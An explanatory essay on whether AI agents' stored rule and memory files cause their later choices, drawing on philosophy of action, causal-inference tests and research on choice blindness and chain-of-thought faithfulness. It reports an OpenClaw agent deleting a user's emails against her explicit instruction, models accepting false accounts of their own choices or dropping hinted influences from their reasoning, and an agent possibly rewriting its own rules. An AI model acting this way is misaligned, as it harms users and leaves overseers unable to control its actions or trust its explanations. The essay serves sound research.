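# Do the Rules AI Agents Write for Themselves Cause Their Choices or Only Describe Them?

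## What are agents' written standing policies, and how do they reach a choice?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads some text, takes an action through a software tool, such as sending an email or editing a file, then reads the result and acts again. Many agents also save text for later use, including rules of work, lessons from earlier tasks and descriptions of their own character. Later runs of the same agent read that text before they act. The text may work as a policy that settles in advance how the agent will behave, as users tend to assume, or it may only describe what the agent would have done anyway.

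### Models, harnesses and sessions

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes text as input and produces text. Training sets its numerical parameters, called weights. In the agents discussed here, the weights then stay fixed, so conversations don't change them. A correction given on Monday won't affect the model on Tuesday unless something puts it into Tuesday's input.

The harness is the ordinary software around the model. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the part of a coding agent that lets the model run commands, search the web and change files. The harness also loads stored files into the model's input, and it starts and ends sessions, which are continuous runs of the agent. The context window is everything the model can read at once, including the instructions, the conversation so far, and every document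 or email the agent has opened. The window has a size limit. When a long session nears that limit, many harnesses replace the earlier text with a shorter summary so that the session can continue. This step is called compaction.

Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, put the arrangement into one line:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \mathcal{I}, o_t, m_t)$$

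Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$. The model draws it from a probability distribution $\pi_\theta$, which depends on the weights $\theta$, the fixed instructions $\mathcal{I}$, the latest observation $o_t$, and $m_t$, the part of stored memory that the harness fetched for this step. A stored rule can affect the action only if it becomes part of the text to the right of the bar. The agent's default disposition, which is what it would tend to do without the rule, comes from the weights and the rest of the input.

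### Instruction files, identity files and lessons

A standing policy is a written rule, lesson or self-description that an agent or its user stores for many later choices. In software work, it is usually an instruction file, a page of working rules that the harness loads at the start of a session. Many coding agents look for a file named AGENTS.md, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses CLAUDE.md. One of Anthropic's examples of a well-written entry is "Run npm test before committing", which means running the project's automatic tests before recording a change. Gloaguen and colleagues cite a count of more than 60,000 public code repositories with such a file. Across the 138 programming tasks they collected from 12 of these repositories, the file averaged 641 words and ranged from 24 to 2,003.

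Developers write many instruction files by hand, but harnesses often have a command that makes the agent survey the project and write the file itself. A developer can include things the model has no way of knowing, such as a team's odd naming convention, whereas a generated file mostly contains what the model could find again by looking. Claude Code also keeps what Anthropic calls auto memory, notes that the model writes from a user's corrections and preferences.

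Identity files describe the agent more than its work. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers to handle email, calendars and messages, has one called SOUL.md. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* documentation, it holds "persona, tone, and boundaries", while AGENTS.md holds operating rules and MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes the boundary "Never send half-baked replies to messaging surfaces" and the explanation "Each session, you wake up fresh. These files are your memory." It ends with an invitation for the agent to revise the file as it learns who it is. In their advice on writing a SOUL.md file, OpenClaw's developers warn against "a giant wall of vibes with no behavioral effect".

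Lessons are short pieces of advice that a model draws from earlier runs. An agent that bought the wrong shoes in a simulated web shop might store "check the size option before pressing Buy". This line of research began in 2023 with Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, in which an agent that failed a task wrote a short diagnosis of the failure, which was added to the input for its next attempt at the same task. ExpeL, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, came later that year and carried lessons across tasks. A model compared successful and failed runs on training tasks and wrote a list of general insights, which the agent read when it met new tasks. In ReasoningBank (2025), by Siru Ouyang and colleagues, the agent judged for itself whether a run had succeeded, wrote short titled lessons from both successes and failures, and retrieved the ones that best matched its current task.

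Luo and colleagues sort this development into stages. An early system stores whole trajectories, the step-by-step records of past runs. A later one has the model criticise and correct each record before storing it. The most recent systems extract a set of rules $\mathcal{K}$ from a batch of similar trajectories, and $\mathcal{K}$ must be far shorter than the trajectories combined. Short rules are attractive because they fit easily into a context window and may apply to new cases, but the model has to choose what to leave out.

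### One rule, from writing to acting

Anthropic gives "always use pnpm, not npm" as an example of an instruction. Both programs install the code libraries that a JavaScript project needs, but npm is the standard one, so a model without the instruction would probably use it. Five things have to happen for the instruction to change what the agent types next week.

Someone has to write the policy down. If a user gives Claude Code an instruction in chat and asks it to remember it, the model saves a note. Otherwise the model decides whether the remark would be useful in a future conversation. Anthropic says it doesn't save something every session, so a correction made in passing may leave no note. The model can also write the wrong note, for instance by limiting the rule to the folder the user was working in when they complained. The risk is greater with lessons, because the model has to work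 out what went wrong before it can advise against it. Luo and colleagues cite research in which errors in stored memory spread to later runs and spoiled what the agent learned from them.

The note then has to stay where the later session will look. Claude Code keeps its auto memory in a folder on one machine and doesn't copy it to other machines or cloud sessions, so if the same user switches to a second laptop, the agent there won't have the rule. Notes can also disappear when the index file nears its size limit, because the harness reminds the model to merge or drop stale entries, and the model has to judge which ones are stale.

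The plainest losses occur at loading, where some limits are fixed numbers. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index, whichever limit comes first, and loads the detailed notes behind the index only when the model opens them. OpenClaw by default cuts a long workspace file at 20,000 characters. Its documentation reserves MEMORY.md for the main private session, so a rule in that file is absent when the agent works in a group chat. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* explains that in the company's agent Hermes, a newly saved note enters the model's standing instructions only from the next session. Systems with large stores of lessons retrieve only the entries closest in meaning to the present situation, so a rule about pnpm may not surface if the task description never mentions installing anything. Luo and colleagues point out that such a search can also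 treat outdated knowledge as highly relevant.

A rule can also load and then drop out later in the session. After compaction, Claude Code restores the project's main CLAUDE.md by rereading it from disk, but it has no file from which to restore an instruction that the user gave only in conversation. Such an instruction survives if the summary happens to include it, and Anthropic says the automatic summary "guesses" what to include.

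Even when a rule is in the context window, it may not affect the model's next action, because it competes with everything else there. Anthropic describes both CLAUDE.md and auto memory as "context, not enforced configuration". It recommends fewer than 200 lines per instruction file because longer files reduce adherence, and it warns that when two instructions conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily. Anthropic gives no measurements to support these remarks about its own product, but a company has little reason to invent such a weakness.

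The last step is the action itself. The model may process a rule that requires pnpm, even repeat it in its reasoning, and still run npm. A later section covers how often agents obey their instruction files. An agent may also use pnpm for reasons other than the rule. The project may contain a lock file (a list of exact library versions) that pnpm generated, and a competent model would see it and choose pnpm without the rule. Or the developer may have installed a hook, a small program that the harness runs before each action and that blocks npm whatever the model decides. In both cases, an observer sees behaviour that matches the rule, but the rule did not contribute to it.

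### The OpenClaw email case

An incident in February 2026 involved several of these steps. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, had OpenClaw running on a Mac mini. She asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting. Yue had to run to the machine to stop it, according to Goldman's (2026) Fortune article, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) describes speakers debating the episode on the main stage of Mobile World Congress the following week.

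Yue attributed the failure to compaction. The workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to fill the context window, and when the context was then summarized, she wrote, the agent "lost my original instruction". Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that the instruction had existed only in the chat, where compaction can remove it. On that account, the rule was no longer in the context when the model acted, so the model could neither obey nor disobey it.

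The agent gave a different explanation. Yue asked it afterwards whether it remembered her telling it not to act without approval, and Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes its answer: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." In the same message, the agent said it had already written a hard rule into MEMORY.md: "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute". Its claim to remember is weak evidence, because Yue's question restated the instruction, and a model could agree that it remembered even if the instruction was not in its context window during the deletions. The evidence that it wrote the rule to the file is also the agent's own statement.

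A leftover instruction may also have caused the deletions. Yue had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a reply in which she allowed that she might have missed one. So the deletions could have come from a missing rule, a forgotten rule telling the agent to be proactive, or a trained tendency to get on with the job. We can't tell which from one incident. The coverage also doesn't follow the agent far enough to show whether the new rule changed how it handled email.

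### Three relations between text and choice

Most people who build agents assume that the written rules cause the choices. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a research group that has run such agents, states that the files and conventions in an agent's workspace define its behaviour. Luo and colleagues call extracted rules a "policy prior", a starting point that shifts the model's choices before it processes the case. If this is right, the rule in MEMORY.md makes the next mass deletion less likely, and erasing the rule would bring the risk back. The text would then have causal efficacy, meaning that changing it alone would change what the agent does.

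A more deflationary view is that the text is post-hoc rationalization, which the model writes to fit choices it has already made. After finishing a task, an agent looks over the record and writes a principle that makes sense of its conduct, or an apology that treats its misconduct as a lapse from a principle. A rule written after an action can't have caused that action, but it might still govern the next one. On the deflationary view it doesn't, and later sessions will act as they would have without the rule, then write another rationalization.

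Another possibility is that the same trained dispositions produce both the text and the choice. In the notation above, a model with weights $\theta$ writes the note, and a model with the same $\theta$ later picks the action. If training has made the model cautious with other people's data, it will tend to write cautious rules and also to act cautiously, so the rules will predict its conduct well. The text would then be an accurate and useful description of the agent, but it would not influence the agent's choices, so deleting the file would not change them.

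All of these relations can hold for one agent, for different lines in the same file. An arbitrary convention, such as using pnpm over npm, is a good candidate for text that causes the choice, because the model would probably choose npm by default. A line such as "be genuinely helpful" is a poor candidate, since developers already train their models hard to be helpful. To find out which relation holds, somebody has to change the text, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the choice changes, because watching an agent act in line with its files can't settle the question.

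## What would show that a written rule caused a choice?

Philosophers of action have long faced the same difficulty with people. Suppose a woman promises to visit her uncle and does, but she also likes the bakery on his street. She knew the promise gave her a reason to go, but she may have gone for the bread. In his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", Donald Davidson used this difference between having a reason and acting for that reason to argue that reasons are causes. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quotes the central passage, where Davidson writes that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it".

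For Davidson, a reason consists of a favourable attitude towards some kind of action and a belief that the action in question is of that kind. His opponents held that citing a reason explains an action by making it look sensible, not by identifying its cause. Davidson replied that this leaves the word "because" unexplained. The promise makes the visit look sensible whether or not she went because of it, so something more has to distinguish a reason she acted on from one she merely had. He could find no good candidate except causation. Some philosophers still disagree, though in 2009 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy described the causal view as the dominant position.

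Suppose an agent's instruction file contains the rule "ask before deleting files", and the agent asks before it deletes a file. This doesn't show that the rule caused the agent to ask, because its action would also match the rule if it had asked out of habit.

Davidson also saw that a reason can cause an action in the wrong way. He imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows he could do it by loosening his grip, and this thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip without choosing to. A written rule could affect a model in a similar way. Perhaps any extra paragraph in the input makes a model more likely to pause and ask questions. The rule about deleting files would then cause the model to ask more questions, but a paragraph about date formats would have had the same effect.

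Conforming to a rule, which means acting as it requires for whatever reason, differs from following it. People follow a rule when it guides them, so that with a different rule they would have acted differently. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), a thesis about people using a photocopier with a computerised help system, includes an example of conforming. Researchers who study conversation have worked out rules for who speaks next. At each point where a turn could end, the current speaker may pick the next one, failing that someone else may start, and failing that the speaker may carry on. Suchman notes that people talk in this orderly way without being able to state the rules. The researchers wrote the rules to describe what speakers already did. An agent's notes might likewise describe what it already does, except that the same model produces both the behaviour and the description.

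### Plans as programs and plans as resources

Suchman argues mainly against the idea that plans produce actions. She opens by comparing two navigators. The European plots a course on a chart and relates every move to it, and if something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before he responds. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards an objective and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water against the boat. He can point to his objective at any moment, but he can't describe his course. Suchman contends that all action, including the European's, is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's. Plans, she writes, "neither determine the actual course of situated action, nor adequately reconstruct it". A plan made in advance is too vague to settle what to do at each moment, and citing it afterwards leaves out the improvising and makes the action look as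 though it went according to plan. The deflationary view makes a similar claim about agents' notes.

Suchman's thesis became a book in 1987. A University of Oslo lecture note, *Planer og situert handling* (2023), quotes the book's comparison of a plan to a map. Suchman wrote that it would be absurd to claim that a map controlled a traveller's movements, and that in the same way "it is wrong to imagine plans as controlling actions".

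She also describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. Students asked yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, believing that a counsellor in the next room was answering. The answers were random, but the students found consistent advice in them. When one answer contradicted an earlier one, they decided that the counsellor had changed his mind or had some deeper purpose. Someone who reads an agent's rules and then its transcript can just as easily find a fit between them.

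In *What are plans for?*, a 1988 MIT memo published as an article in 1990, Agre and Chapman apply the dispute to machines. In one view, a plan is a program that a clever planner writes and a simple device carries out mechanically, step by step. In the view they prefer, a plan is a communication, like directions from a friend, and its user has to keep working out what it means in the situation at hand. They explicitly reject the claim that an agent acts as it does because it has a certain plan.

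Their own program, Pengi, played a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. In one situation the penguin has to move a cube into line with a bee and then kick it again. A planning system would write four steps and carry them out. Pengi may make the same moves, but "for quite different reasons". The planning system makes the last kick because it has reached step four. Pengi has no plan, and kicks because it can see that the cube is in line with the bee. A recording of the game wouldn't show which system was playing, but moving the bee just before the last kick might, because a system that carried out its steps blindly would kick anyway.

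Agre and Chapman also show how much people add to the instructions they follow. They gave three people who didn't know the area a one-sentence description of the walk from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway. It didn't mention that one street had no sign or that a fence forced a detour, but all three got there. In tapes of people playing arcade games together, one player would shout "Turn left!" and the other might first turn right to shoot a monster lying in wait. Viewers generally agreed that the second player had carried out the instruction. So a rule can guide an agent even when the agent departs from its wording, and a researcher who scores only literal compliance would miss that influence.

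Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon defended the older view in *Situated Action*. They took the new movement to be denying that symbolic processing is at the heart of intelligence, which they thought was a mistake. Much of this dispute no longer matters for agents built on language models, because one harness can contain both sorts of plan. It can include a program, such as a hook that blocks npm, and a communication that the model has to interpret, such as the line "use pnpm" in an instruction file.

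A written rule can be a resource and still cause choices. A map doesn't control a traveller, but she may well end up somewhere else if she is given a different one. The resource view rules out a fixed link from text to action, but for causation it is enough that changing the text changes how likely each action is.

### The causal diagram

An agent's trained dispositions can shape both the note it writes and the choice it makes. So can its history, meaning earlier tasks, corrections from the user and the present state of the project. The dispute is over whether the note itself also affects the choice.

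Observation alone could be very misleading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful model writes itself a rule about asking and asks in 95 of 100 runs, while a hasty model writes no such rule and asks in 40. The rule might account for none of the 55-point difference.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation that keeps the two things apart. The effect of having note $n_1$ instead of note $n_0$ is

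$$P(\text{choice} \mid do(\text{note}=n_1)) - P(\text{choice} \mid do(\text{note}=n_0))$$

The expression $P(\text{choice} \mid \text{note}=n_1)$ is the probability of the choice among cases where the note is $n_1$. Those cases mostly involve the sort of agent that writes such notes. The $do$ means that somebody sets the note to $n_1$, whatever the agent would have written. This removes the arrows into the note and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. If the choice still varies with the note, the disputed arrow from note to choice exists.

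This is nearly impossible with people, because nobody can delete the woman's promise from her mind and repeat Sunday. But an experimenter can edit an agent's file, start a new session with the same weights, tools and task, and do this as often as the budget allows.

Two runs that start out differing only in the note can differ in other ways once the agent acts. If the agent asks a question in only one run, for example, only that run's later input includes an answer. Comparing whole runs therefore measures the note's direct influence together with the effects of these later differences. To measure the note's direct influence on one decision, the experimenter can replay an identical record up to that decision and vary only the note.

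The formula also needs a choice of $n_0$. A rule has its effect compared with something, and different comparisons can give very different answers.

### What to put in place of the note

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies several interventions to the lessons and trajectories that agents store. The same methods work on a standing policy such as "ask before deleting files".

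The removal test deletes the rule and any heading above it. If the agent still asks as often as before, it didn't need the rule to ask in those tasks. If it asks less often, the deleted text affected its behavior, but the cause could be the rule's meaning, the heading, or just the presence of more text.

Blanking helps to separate these. It removes the rule but keeps the heading ("Here is a distilled insight from past trajectories:", in an example from Zhao and colleagues). If the agent behaves as it did with the full note, the words of the rule weren't needed, and the heading may have been enough to make the model careful. Filler replaces the rule with a string of symbols such as "%$#&" to check whether the amount of text alone has an effect.

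Replacing the rule with irrelevant text is usually a better test than removing it, because the replacement can be just as fluent and have the same length and format. For example, "Write dates with the year first" could replace the rule about deleting. If the agent's choices differ between the two versions, the content of the text caused the difference. This rules out the possibility that any paragraph would have made the agent hesitate. But the irrelevant text can also distract the agent, which would make the real rule look more useful than it is, so it makes sense to test removal too.

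Corruption changes key parts of a note and leaves the rest intact, for instance by replacing "deleting" with "renaming". It tests whether the details matter or only the general tone. If the agent's choice stays the same, the result is hard to interpret, because a competent reader can often guess what a garbled instruction meant. For stored trajectories, Zhao and colleagues also shuffled the steps to test whether the agent uses their order.

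A reversal test replaces a rule such as "ask before deleting files" with its opposite, "delete files without asking". An agent that follows whatever the file contains will stop asking, while one whose behavior only happened to match the original rule will continue. If the agent keeps asking, that doesn't prove the original rule had no influence, since a model may follow a safe instruction but resist a reckless one.

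An exchange experiment gives each of two agents the other's notes. If an agent becomes more cautious after receiving a cautious agent's notes, the text caused the change; if not, the caution comes from the model's dispositions. When both agents run on the same model, only their histories differ, so the swap shows whether the notes preserve the effects of those histories. An advantage of exchange is that real agents wrote all the notes. Agre and Chapman hold that using your own plan is much like using someone else's. If they are right, borrowed notes should work about as well as an agent's own.

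Researchers can check the experiment itself by adding an arbitrary command, such as "begin every summary with the word kestrel", to the file that contains the rule being tested. The model wouldn't otherwise begin summaries with that word, so if it does, the file reached the model and the model responded to it. If the word doesn't appear, a finding that the real rule had no effect means very little. Obeying the command doesn't show that the model would use vaguer advice from the same file, because short, explicit commands are about the easiest to obey.

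### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. An agent tidies a project folder 100 times with each version of its file, and the experimenter counts the runs in which it asks before deleting anything.

| Text in the file | Runs in which the agent asked | Difference from the real rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Ask before deleting files" | 90 | – |
| No rule | 84 | 6 points (removal effect) |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 86 | 4 points (content effect) |
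| "Delete files without asking" | 30 | 60 points (reversal effect) |

The deletion test alone understates a rule's influence when the rule matches what the agent would have done anyway. Without the rule, the agent already asks in 84 runs, so the rule could raise that rate by at most 16 points. Reversing the rule shows that it can have a large effect when it conflicts with the agent's default.

Of the 60-point difference in caution between the original and reversed rules, the reversed rule accounts for 54, because it lowers the agent's score from its default of 84 to 30. The original rule accounts for the other 6, so it would be just as wrong to credit it with all 60. An owner could want to know the removal effect, which is what would happen if the rule went missing, or the reversal effect, which is what would happen if someone tampered with the file.

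The same figures answer Davidson's question, though only on average. The agent asked in 90 runs with the rule. Without it the agent would have asked about 84 times, so taking the counts at face value, the rule made the difference in at least

$$\frac{90-84}{90} \approx 7\%$$

of the runs in which the agent asked. The share is exactly 7% if the rule never put the agent off asking when it would otherwise have asked. In most of the runs, then, the agent had a rule that recommended asking and would have asked anyway, like the woman who wanted bread. The counts can't show which runs those were.

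In a second invented case, the agent's default goes against the rule, which is "use pnpm, not npm". The agent uses pnpm in 70 of 100 runs with the rule and 20 of 100 without it. The removal effect is 50 points, so the rule made the difference in at least 50 of the 70 runs that complied, or 71%. Removing the rule is the informative test here, since reversing it could lower the count by at most another 20. The agent disobeys this rule in 30 runs and the rule about deleting in only 10, yet this rule has by far the larger removal effect.

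The strength of an agent's default behavior can also vary from task to task. An agent that usually asks before deleting, even without a written rule, might stop asking when the disk is full and the user is in a hurry. Including such tasks in a test could reveal that removing the rule has a large effect, even if the rule seemed redundant in tasks without those pressures.

### Ways to get the wrong answer

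Many experiments measure whether the agent finished its task, because benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) already score that. Zhao and colleagues define reliance on a text by whether changing it changes behaviour, but their main results are success rates, which can miss such changes. An agent may tidy a folder equally well whether or not it asks first, so a rule that made it ask would appear to have no effect. A test of that rule needs to count how often the agent asks. A note can also help on some tasks and hurt on others, leaving the average unchanged. Zhao and colleagues did find web tasks that agents completed without their lessons and failed with them.

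Some edits to a written rule are too unnatural to be a good test of whether the rule caused a choice. Agents don't write themselves lessons made of punctuation marks, so a model's response to such filler may reflect how it handles damaged input more than how it uses notes. Reversed rules can have the same problem if they call for something no user would want. Using natural-sounding substitutes or exchanging notes reduces the problem.

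The experimenter also has to confirm that the edited note reaches the model. If the harness never loaded a rule, deleting it changes nothing, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the agent ignores its rules. To check, the experimenter can save the exact text the model received in every run and look for the note in it. The experimenter should also search for other copies of the rule. If AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md both contain it, the agent may still follow the remaining copy after one is removed. And if the agent can edit its own files, the experimenter needs to lock them, or the agent may restore the deleted rule in a later run.

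Chance can also produce differences between versions. Language models usually pick each word by a weighted random draw, so the same agent with the same file may ask in one run and not in the next. With 100 runs per version, a removal effect of 6 points has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The true effect could be anything from a decrease of 3 points to an increase of 15, so the 6 points in the table are not evidence that the rule does anything. The content effect is smaller still, at 4 points, and could also be chance. The reversal effect, at 60 points with a margin of about 11, is too large to be explained by chance. The experimenter would need nearly 500 runs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 6 points. Even then, more runs of one task would not show whether the rule has the same effect on other tasks.

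Researchers can avoid some of this noise when they have access to the model's internal scores. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes how a model produces each word. The text so far determines the model's state, the state determines a score for each possible next word, and a selection rule picks one. A model may score a truthful answer far higher than a false one and still produce the false one because of an unlucky draw. The preprint is about lying, but its argument also applies to rules. When an agent is about to either ask or delete, the experimenter can compare the scores for the two options under each version of the note instead of counting draws. This works less well when the choice is spread over many steps, and some companies don't release the scores.

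### Where a text came from and what it does later

Whether an agent was sincere when it wrote a rule doesn't settle whether the rule causes its later choices. Even a rule that a model wrote to excuse something it had just done can affect what the model does later.

Shkolnikov gives an example of how to test whether a model made a choice before reporting it. A user asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". After some more conversation, the user asks for the number and the model answers "7". An experimenter could repeat the game with random sampling turned off until the last answer, so that every repetition is identical up to that point. If the answers still differ, the model can't have settled on a particular number before the user asked for it.

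A made-up report can still affect later answers. "7" is worthless as a report about the past, but once it is in the conversation, the model reads it before every later answer. If the user asks whether the number is odd, the model will very probably say yes, and it would have said no if the draw had produced 8.

Conversely, a model may work out correctly why a task failed and write an honest lesson about it, but the lesson may never affect its later choices. The harness may not retrieve it, or the model may already do the same thing by default. Shkolnikov similarly distinguishes the source of a strategy from the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A person who reads out a misleading script can deceive a listener even if someone else wrote it.

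In the diagram, the arrows into the note represent the text's origin, and $do$ erases exactly those arrows. So the rule that Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent claimed to have added to MEMORY.md after deleting her emails could be an empty apology and still prevent the next deletion. Testing whether it does would take repeated sessions on a copy of the inbox, with and without the rule. The rule's origin matters again once the experiment ends and the file is unlocked, because an agent that can edit its own rules may rewrite one that gets in its way.

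## Are stated reasons made up after the choice?

People usually explain a choice as if they had observed its cause. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested such explanations by controlling what causes a choice and then asking people why they made it. Researchers now run similar tests on language models.

### People explaining their own choices

The best-known evidence comes from a 1977 article by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They laid out four identical pairs of stockings in a shop and asked passers-by which pair was the best. As Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*, people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and they talked instead about differences between the stockings. When asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

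Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little direct access to the causes of their own behaviour. They argued that people explain their own choices much as they would explain a stranger's, by applying a common theory of why people make such choices. The explanation is correct if the theory fits the case, but the person hasn't observed the cause.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller published the main criticism a year later. The position effect shows up only when somebody compares the choices of many shoppers, which no single shopper could do. Even without a position effect, about a quarter of the shoppers would have picked the rightmost pair, so some who denied that position influenced them may have been right. Smith and Miller also objected that the theory was hard to refute, because it treats every accurate report as a lucky guess. They thought psychologists should ask when people can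 report causes accurately, rather than whether they can. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave one answer, that people are fairly reliable about what held their attention, especially if they talk while they work, and much less reliable when asked afterwards why they did something.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues designed a test in 2005 that avoids much of this criticism. They showed people two photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On some trials they used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph. According to Wu's summary, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they explained, often confidently and in detail, why they had chosen a face they had just rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.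 These participants only had to remember which face they had pointed to a few seconds earlier, whereas the shoppers needed to know about other people's choices.

The effect is weaker where people hold firm views. In a later experiment by Hall and colleagues, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps when these involved their own moral opinions.

Wu repeated the trick with text. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better response from 20 pairs written by AI. For four of the 20 choices, the page that asked for reasons displayed the rejected response under the words "You selected this response as the better one." People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why the name Lucifer is associated with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised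 it as "specific and accurate".

Although 91% of the 200 swaps passed without objection, people clearly invented reasons in only 42 of them (21%), where the reasons they gave fitted only the swapped text. In another 69, their reasons fitted the response they had really chosen, so they seem to have remembered why they chose it and overlooked what was on the screen. Another 71 reasons were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". Nine participants never objected during the task but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people may have noticed the swaps and kept quiet.

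### The same trick on language models

Wu then tried a version on 15 language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Each model chose one response from each of 200 pairs and gave its reasons. The experimenter then replied as though the model had chosen the other one ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked what made that response stronger. The model could still read its real choice and reasons in the conversation, whereas the human participants could no longer see both responses.

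Nine models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. In a pilot trial, DeepSeek-V3 first called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". After the experimenter told the model it had preferred A, it praised A for directly addressing the user's request.

In another condition, the experimenter named the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median rate of giving way was 91.4% across the 13 models with usable data. Unlike a model that accepts a false attribution, a model that gives way to pressure may correctly identify its earlier choice and still change its answer. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, since many of the pairs were close calls. But models that almost always corrected the false attribution also abandoned the same choices under pressure, so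 an accurate record of a choice isn't enough to make a model stick to it.

Wu also tested false attribution on models that had given only a letter in the first turn, without reasons. Acceptance of the false attribution rose significantly in four of the 15 models. The largest rise was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%, and the claim in Wu's abstract that blindness surges to over 50% is based on this one model. Six models still detected nearly every false attribution, and acceptance fell in one model.

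For some models, then, the written reasons were the main evidence of what they had chosen. An agent in a new session has less evidence than any model in this experiment, because both the old conversation and the options may be gone. If it finds a stored note about preferring one supplier over another last week, it may have no way to check whether that is true.

### A choice that did not exist until someone asked

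The choice blindness experiments involved real choices that could be misreported. Shkolnikov tested whether a model will report a choice it never made, by running the secret-number game on two models that anyone can download, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model had ten numbered options to choose from, but the experimenter's software wrote the reply "DONE" for it. The text was therefore identical in every run, so no run could contain a secret choice that another lacked. When the experimenter later asked which option the model had chosen, its answers were spread over all ten.

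In a comparison condition, the instructions included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models then assigned about 99.9% of the answer probability to option 8. When asked for the value listed under that number, both models answered correctly in all 160 cases. So the models could keep a secret choice reliably when the text contained one.

Shkolnikov also let the model's random sampling pick an option and left that pick in the conversation. The model's preference then matched it in about 99% of the continuations, even though chance had helped decide that pick.

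The models' explanations followed the same pattern. After picking an option at random, the model gave a reason for that option. In a control condition, the instructions supplied both the choice and a reason for it (that 8 is an even number), and the model repeated that reason. A model can therefore report a reason from its input, or produce one when the input contains none. Someone who reads only the explanation may not be able to tell which happened.

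Earlier in 2026, Yifan Luo and colleagues asked models about a secret at several points in a guessing game and interpreted the changing answers as a drifting belief. Shkolnikov found similar changes when the text contained no secret choice, and almost none when it did. In that set-up, the apparent drift came from repeatedly asking about a secret that wasn't in the text.

This argument covers only choices that differ from run to run. A model may still have a preference, such as for the number 7, before anyone asks. Many agents also write private reasoning before they reply. If an agent wrote "I'll take 8" in that reasoning and the harness kept the text, the agent would have a real choice to report later.

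### Does written reasoning produce the answer?

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model can settle on an answer early and spend the rest of the text justifying it, so the stated reasons can be made up after the choice even when they appear before the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) directly compares this with Nisbett and Wilson's work.

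Researchers can test a model's stated reasoning by planting a cause and checking whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with biased prompts, some of which included an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The suggestions changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their written reasoning.

The other way is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced several such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and reworded it. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly by task. The rewording tested whether the exact choice of words carried hidden information that was useful to the model, and the researchers found no sign that this contributed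 much to accuracy. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains that such interventions are necessary because a chain of thought can match the answer very well even when the model worked out the answer directly from the question.

Later work with planted hints gave more varied results. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young used the same kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, in nearly 42,000 runs, and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search also found mentions of the hints far more often in the reasoning (roughly 87.5%) than in the final answers (28.6%). Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it. The keyword counts can't show this, because a final answer is usually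 shorter than the reasoning and leaves out a great deal. The acknowledgement rates also depend on the scoring, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Smith and Miller's objection also applies to these tests. A model has the hint in its input and could mention it, but it can't observe what it would have answered without the hint. Reasoning that leaves out the hint may still affect the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such reasoning can be faithful. It replaces all the reasoning with three dots in cases that fail the hint test and checks whether the answer changes.

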